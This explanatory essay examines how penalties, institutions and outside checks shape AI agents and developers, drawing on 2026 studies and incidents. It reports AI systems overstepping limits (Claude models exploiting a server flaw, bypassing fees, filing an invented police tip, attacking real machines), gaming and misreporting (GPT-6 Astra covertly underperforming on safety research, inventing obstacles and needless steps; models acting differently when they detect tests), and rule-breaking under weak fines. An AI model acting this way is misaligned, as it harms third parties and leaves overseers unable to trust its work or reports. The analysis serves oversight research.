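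Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether punishment helps by running one game with and without it. In human groups, the chance to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among Qwen 2.5 models, it lowered them at all six sizes tested, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. Models of some sizes tended to punish the most generous players. Qwen 2.5 is an old family of fairly small models, so the result may not hold for current ones. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a penalty that works on people will work on a model.

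Agents can also write the rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a fishery proposed laws as short computer programs, voted on them and then had to follow them. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but it made no difference when scarcity was deadly, though perhaps no law could have fed everyone then.

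### Rules that get in each other's way

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* warns that fixing one problem in a group of agents can create another. Its main example is a scientific journal run by AI agents. To stop agents from flooding the journal with papers and leaving the reviewing to others, the journal could require them to earn the right to publish by reviewing. But agents might then write superficial reviews or trade favourable ones. Making the best reviewers into editors could reward conformity. Sharing information helps agents build on each other's work, but it also spreads early mistakes and makes their judgements less independent. Openness makes agents easier to hold to account, but it also helps them coordinate without permission.

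What triggers a penalty also matters. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated a market in which complaints damaged the reputations of merchants run by AI. Because some complaints are mistaken, the rules ignored a few. A merchant instructed to exploit this allowance misjudged it and lied too much. When every complaint beyond the allowance lowered its reputation, harm to consumers stayed between 0.24 and 0.35 on the study's scale. When the penalty came only after complaints crossed a threshold, the merchant could profit between penalties, and harm reached 0.52 to 0.71.

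*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* proposes testing such choices on matched populations that have the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. This would provide the control group that Waites lacked. Researchers would have to measure separately how well the agents did the work and whether they kept to the purposes people had set. Even then, an experiment can't show whether those purposes were legitimate.

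### Costs and preferences

*Alignment as Institutional Design* argues that institutions change the consequences of behavior rather than preferences, and applies this idea to a single AI system whose five modules would compete for computing resources. If one module invented a fact that contradicted the knowledge module's records, it would lose resources in later rounds, so honesty would become the better strategy. The paper reports no experiment. Its stated limitations are that the modules might all settle for bland answers, since none would lose resources by doing so, and that people would still have to choose the values and keep monitoring the system.

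Institutions can change people's dispositions as well as their incentives. Fining parents in Haifa for late daycare pickups may have weakened their sense of obligation, and students from countries with stronger institutions cheated less even when nobody could catch them. Penalties leave an AI model's dispositions unchanged only if they are kept out of training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training models further on the institution's records of sanctions and recoveries. Penalties would then change the model's dispositions and become part of its upbringing.

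Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that mentioning a small, unlikely fine can make a model comply less often, even without training it to respond to fines. They had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a toner supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but a state regulation required an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when its instructions stated the rule as a command and didn't mention a fine. It complied 34% of the time when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. With strong enforcement, it again complied every time. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time with or without the small fine.

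A small fine could never reduce compliance if it only added a cost to breaking the rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to the Haifa fines. The arithmetic is also consistent with the result. Certification cost an extra $2,400, so skipping it was worth risking a fine of the same size unless an audit was certain.

But the company would have paid the fine, and the model had nothing to lose. At most, Gemini was weighing the fine on its employer's behalf, whereas a clerk fears for her own job. Penalties also weren't the strongest influence. When the instructions described the rule neutrally and mentioned the small fine, an employee's urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less.

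### Deterred or imitating?

Language models learn from human writing, which includes the famous Haifa study and many accounts of people who obey because they fear a fine. A model that behaves well under a heavy penalty may be weighing the penalty against the gain, or it may be repeating a pattern from its training text.

Most of the results fit both explanations. When Okamoto and colleagues told Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined, its compliance rose from 8% to 92%, although the stated fine and the chance of an audit were the same. This could be the response of a calculating agent that reasonably concluded audits were more likely than it had thought, or of an imitating agent that did what frightened companies do in the news.

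Teo's tests distinguish better between the explanations. Whether the sanction was called a "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points" had no consistent effect on contributions, which is evidence against the crudest kind of imitation, where a model reacts to a frightening word. But although the models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, they kept cooperating when the instructions announced the final round, at which point a selfish, calculating player would have stopped. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a way of playing that suits the type of game rather than working out how to play this particular one.

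Other models may calculate more. Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation did collapse in the last round. This isn't decisive evidence of calculation, because game theory textbooks describe the same collapse and the models may be repeating it.

A better experiment would use cases where an agent that calculates would act differently from one that follows the familiar story. Suppose colluding earns a firm 100, and the researchers vary both the penalty and its description.

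| Penalty for colluding | Expected loss | If the model calculates | If it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Criminal fine" of 5,000, with a 1% chance | 50 | Colludes | Probably complies |
| "Account adjustment" of 150, certain | 150 | Complies | Probably colludes |

The researchers could then stop enforcing the rule without announcing it. A model that responds to penalties should start colluding again as violations go unpunished, while an imitator should keep complying as long as the instructions are worded the same way.

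*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related experiment that would give a model a goal and a rule of conduct, then raise the value of the goal beyond anything in its training. A model that weighs the stakes should break the rule more often as they rise, while one that treats all such situations alike should break it at a constant rate. Researchers would also count how many rounds of further training it takes to undo the model's good behaviour.

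In both designs, a model told to maximise profit will treat a fine as a cost because of that instruction, so the experiment would show that it can calculate but not that penalties matter to it. To test whether they do, researchers would have to leave out the instruction and threaten something the model already seems to pursue, such as finishing its task.

Whether the model is deterred by the risk of getting caught or is imitating law-abiding people would affect how to supervise it. If it is deterred, its overseers need to keep the chance of detection high and should expect it to cheat wherever they can't see. If it is imitating law-abiding people, it may behave well even when nobody is watching. But that good conduct comes from its training, which fits the rival view that trust rests on upbringing, and it may fail in situations that people have never written about.

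## AI systems in use: incidents and the checks on developers

Anthropic trains Claude to have good values but doesn't assume that the training has succeeded. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that a model may come out of training with flawed values and not know it. It therefore asks Claude to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining people's legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or stop it. Claude is asked to put this even above its ethics. It can object and can refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to get its own way.

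### Four cases

Anthropic defends this priority by asking what would happen if Claude turned out to have good or bad values, and if Claude did or didn't accept oversight.

| | Accepts oversight | Resists oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose very little | Probably no catastrophe, but only by luck |
| Bad values | People can prevent a disaster | Possible catastrophe |

The reasoning is much like Hume's. Nobody can yet verify whether a model is trustworthy, so it is prudent to choose the policy that is tolerable either way. Auditing a clerk takes up an afternoon of his time if he is honest and prevents him from stealing if he is not.

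Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and accepting oversight does 1 unit of harm if the model's values are good. Oversight is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the values are bad. If oversight does 50 units of harm, perhaps because people take months to approve a treatment the model rightly recommends, the chance has to be nearly 5%. If the overseers would also prevent only half of the disasters, it has to be about 9%. So oversight can be worthwhile even when it does a fairly large amount of harm, but if the overseers are also incompetent, it is worthwhile only if bad values are quite likely.

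The risk of a model accepting oversight also depends on who oversees it. Anthropic concedes that a model that always submitted to control would rely on the people in charge having good intentions. A bad developer could retrain a good model into a bad one, and a model that accepted oversight wouldn't resist the retraining. Anthropic reduces this danger by telling Claude that it need not cooperate with people who steal the model or staff who bypass the company's official procedures. This doesn't protect against bad decisions the company makes through those procedures.

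Claude's acceptance of oversight comes from the same training as its values, whereas a clerk's auditors come from outside. Suppose training fails to instill good values in 2% of models and acceptance of oversight in 2%. If the failures are independent, both occur in one model in 2,500. If one fault causes both, they occur together in one model in 50, and the second safeguard adds nothing. Anthropic tries to keep the failures independent by asking Claude to value oversight for its own sake, even if it rejects the reasons for it. That seems wise, but only experience can show whether it works.

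Anthropic admits that it may be limiting Claude in ways it would regret if it could verify the model's values, and says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. Until someone can verify those values directly, people have to judge the model by its record.

### Finishing the job

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. An unreleased model that had lost the practice copy of a government form submitted the real one. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw in the server to finish the calculation. Another model found a way into a state agency's database without paying the fee.

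Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence, since Claude worked around obstacles when it should have stopped. It says the effects were minimal, and nothing in these cases suggests an intent to hurt anyone. But trying to finish a task does not justify taking unauthorized actions to do it.

In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample text and wasn't trying to deceive the police. Most people wouldn't need a rule against inventing evidence about a murder, just as the worker in Hadfield's story doesn't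 need one about the vase.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the department's crime centre. Anthropic found it ten weeks later, a delay the department called unacceptable. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government now requires AI companies to notify people affected by such incidents.

Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal tests and built automatic detectors. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), the detectors blocked every disclosed case when the company checked them. But Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is an easy test to pass. Cutting off the internet is more reliable because nobody has to recognise the misconduct first, though it protects the public only from models still in testing.

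### Values without the usual checks

Earlier in the year, Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic says that the models in the first three cases it found had their safety training but not the monitoring and filters it normally adds before release. These exercises came close to being an accidental test of how trained values perform without those checks.

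The false information partly excuses the models. In a fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its assigned target by mistake and tried eight times to leave the exercise before attacking somebody else's machine, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The model seems to have believed the machine was part of the exercise.

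This excuse doesn't cover everything. In July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected with a test that the UK's AI Security Institute was running. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Brereton's witnesses in the Australian inquiry also understood the law of war. Asking a model about its values may show only that it knows the right answer.

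All four of Anthropic's cases happened in exercises built by the same outside company, so one weakness in the testing affected several models. Anthropic found the cases by searching 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No hospital could review its surgeons' conduct in such detail, but Anthropic did the search months after some of the attacks.

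OpenAI had a faster check but still acted slowly. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run ended about two and a half hours later. In that time, an agent taking 10,000 actions an hour could take 25,000. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a better arrangement, in which software blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person.

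### A scruple and a lie

In November 2026, OpenAI reported misconduct that is much harder to detect than a break-in. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

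To test this, OpenAI made two versions of the same programming tasks, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* gives the size of the remaining gap as OpenAI removed more and more of the runs.

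| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Astra seems to have had moral objections. Safety researchers often have to do things that look sinister, such as training a model to misbehave so they can learn to catch it. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it can't rule out motives the model never wrote down. It thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. The last row of the table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the runs with ethical doubts may have differed in other ways too.

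When GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks, it acted like a clerk who disapproves of a contract and quietly loses the paperwork, not like one who lacks a conscience. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who thought an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. Anthropic's constitution similarly compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation he has concerns about rather than stop partway through.

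Astra's training may even have taught it to conceal its reluctance. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, when developers reward a model for what it does. In some tests, one automated grader scored secretly holding back higher than either refusing openly or doing the work. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the gap to grow. If it did, Astra's training resembled the upbringing of a child whose parents teach honesty but reward tactful lies.

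OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, perhaps because unfinished work looks like ordinary failure. Frustrated researchers noticed it, and a controlled experiment confirmed it. Sol, the less capable model, did better in this respect. Before OpenAI launched Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that progress in intelligence doesn't guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

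Character training may still reduce cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security firm Gray Swan measured how often agents from different developers cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, two recent Claude models 4.1%, and models from several other companies more than 10%. The models had the same opportunities to cheat under the same rules, so differences in training are the likeliest explanation. This supports the rival view, which places more trust in training. But even at the lowest rate, an agent with 1,000 such opportunities a day would cheat about eight times. Some models may also have cheated less because they recognised that they were being tested.

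### Announced inspections

In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts, as a school can on the day it expects inspectors. Olken's Indonesian villagers also knew about their audits in advance, but the auditors would be inspecting the finished road, so the villagers couldn't build it well for the audit and badly afterwards. A safety test, by contrast, only samples a model's conduct before the conduct that matters.

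The harm depends on how well a model can tell tests from real work. A model that always suspected a test, like a Brazilian mayor who never knows when the lottery will pick his town, might behave well everywhere. If it could always tell the difference, its test results would be weak evidence of its behaviour in use. OpenAI's figures for six models fall between these extremes. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

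OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test with how often they did so in similar situations in anonymised records from its programming tool. Surprisingly, all six did better in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In the test, models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed what it was about, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because the warning then looked like a trick.

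The researchers could only roughly match test cases with real ones, and they studied only six models. Still, the study shows that recognising a test can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help a customer choose between models, even though it gave a poor estimate of how often each would misbehave.

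By Anthropic's own scoring, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for saying little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. Readers of the safety report therefore can't tell which way to correct its results.

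Monitoring models in use can catch some of what tests miss, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening.

### Who holds the company to its constitution?

The people who train a model also choose its values, mark its tests and decide when to release it. If outsiders can't judge the model's character, they may have to trust the character of these people instead.

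Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that Anthropic's constitution doesn't bind the company as its name suggests. Anthropic writes, enforces and interprets the document, roles that a state divides among different people, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. Customers' rights depend on their contracts. In court filings, Anthropic said the model it supplies to the US government is less likely to refuse requests that the company would prohibit for civilians. Klaassen and Schroeder also point out that Anthropic weakened an earlier safety policy, which had committed it to stop developing certain dangerous models even if rivals pulled ahead.

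Anthropic holds the power over Claude's constitution, but publishing it still does some good, because outsiders can point out when the company departs from it. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic has explained its conduct without answering to a forum that can impose consequences. Its dispute with the Pentagon suggests that contracts are a more useful check, because a customer has to renegotiate a contract to change it, while Anthropic can change the constitution alone. The Defense Department wanted its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic's terms ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

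Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can act against the company's managers. It elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, as Fortune reported when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Madison wanted the same kind of separation between the branches of government. On almost everything other than the Trust's choice of directors, one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote. They keep this vote even if they give away the 80% of their equity they have pledged, and lose it only after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining.

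This arrangement stops shareholders from forcing the founders to release models sooner, but also from forcing them to be more careful, so the public depends more on seven people's judgement. The trust can replace most of the directors, but directors need to know what is going wrong. The board of Ian Paterson's hospital, for example, heard about a favourable review of his service but not about the critical ones.

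### Inspectors from outside

The false passes in Gujarat became much rarer when factories could no longer choose and pay their own auditors. AI companies are closer to the old system. After four attacks during its cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate them all. METR may do this honestly, but Anthropic still chose its own investigator. Outside evaluators also struggle with the pace of development and the rising price of computing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

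Outsiders can also try to judge a company by its published results. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra gave hardly any details of one test and omitted even the number of questions. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that OpenAI itself has said decisions about the pace of AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine.

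Rival companies can inspect each other. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Competitors have a reason to look hard for faults, which is roughly how Madison expected ambition to check ambition. But both companies also had reasons to be lenient, since both would suffer if the public lost confidence in AI and each knew that the other was testing its models too. The models were also already public, so a bad result would have come too late to stop their release.

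Government testers can avoid that delay. The UK government says its AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release. A public body doesn't need developers' fees, and a test before release can prevent a disaster too large for any developer to pay for. But the institute's own test led to the attack that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated, so inspectors need checks as well.

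AI companies sometimes hold back their own models. OpenAI scrapped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after its own tests found that the model sometimes carried on without permission and misreported what it had done. This was an expensive decision for a company facing close competition, which suggests that its internal checks have some force. But outsiders can't tell how many other models should also have been held back.

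### Staff who leave

People inside AI companies, like those in hospitals and armies, can see problems that outsiders can't. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

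Resignations warn the public, but they can weaken a company's internal checks. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would report a dangerous shortcut, and 15 of them resign. If three random researchers see the next shortcut, the chance that at least one would report it falls from about 66% to 45%. Leaving may still be right if the publicity or the loss of talent changes what the company does.

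### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to make several of these checks compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess the risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government would be able to block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

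Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company that delays training voluntarily can change its mind when a rival catches up, as the weakened safety policy suggests. A law would hold its rivals back too. Evaluators placed inside the company might also learn things that it leaves out of its reports, but after a few years they might come to think like its staff, which is a reason to rotate them.

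David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company as rich as Anthropic can afford inspectors more easily than a small competitor can. But the power to block training would most affect the leading companies, including Anthropic. Amodei may want safety, an advantage over competitors, or both. Legislators can judge the plan without knowing his motive by asking who would appoint and pay the evaluators, and whether a small company with a harmless model would have to let them in.
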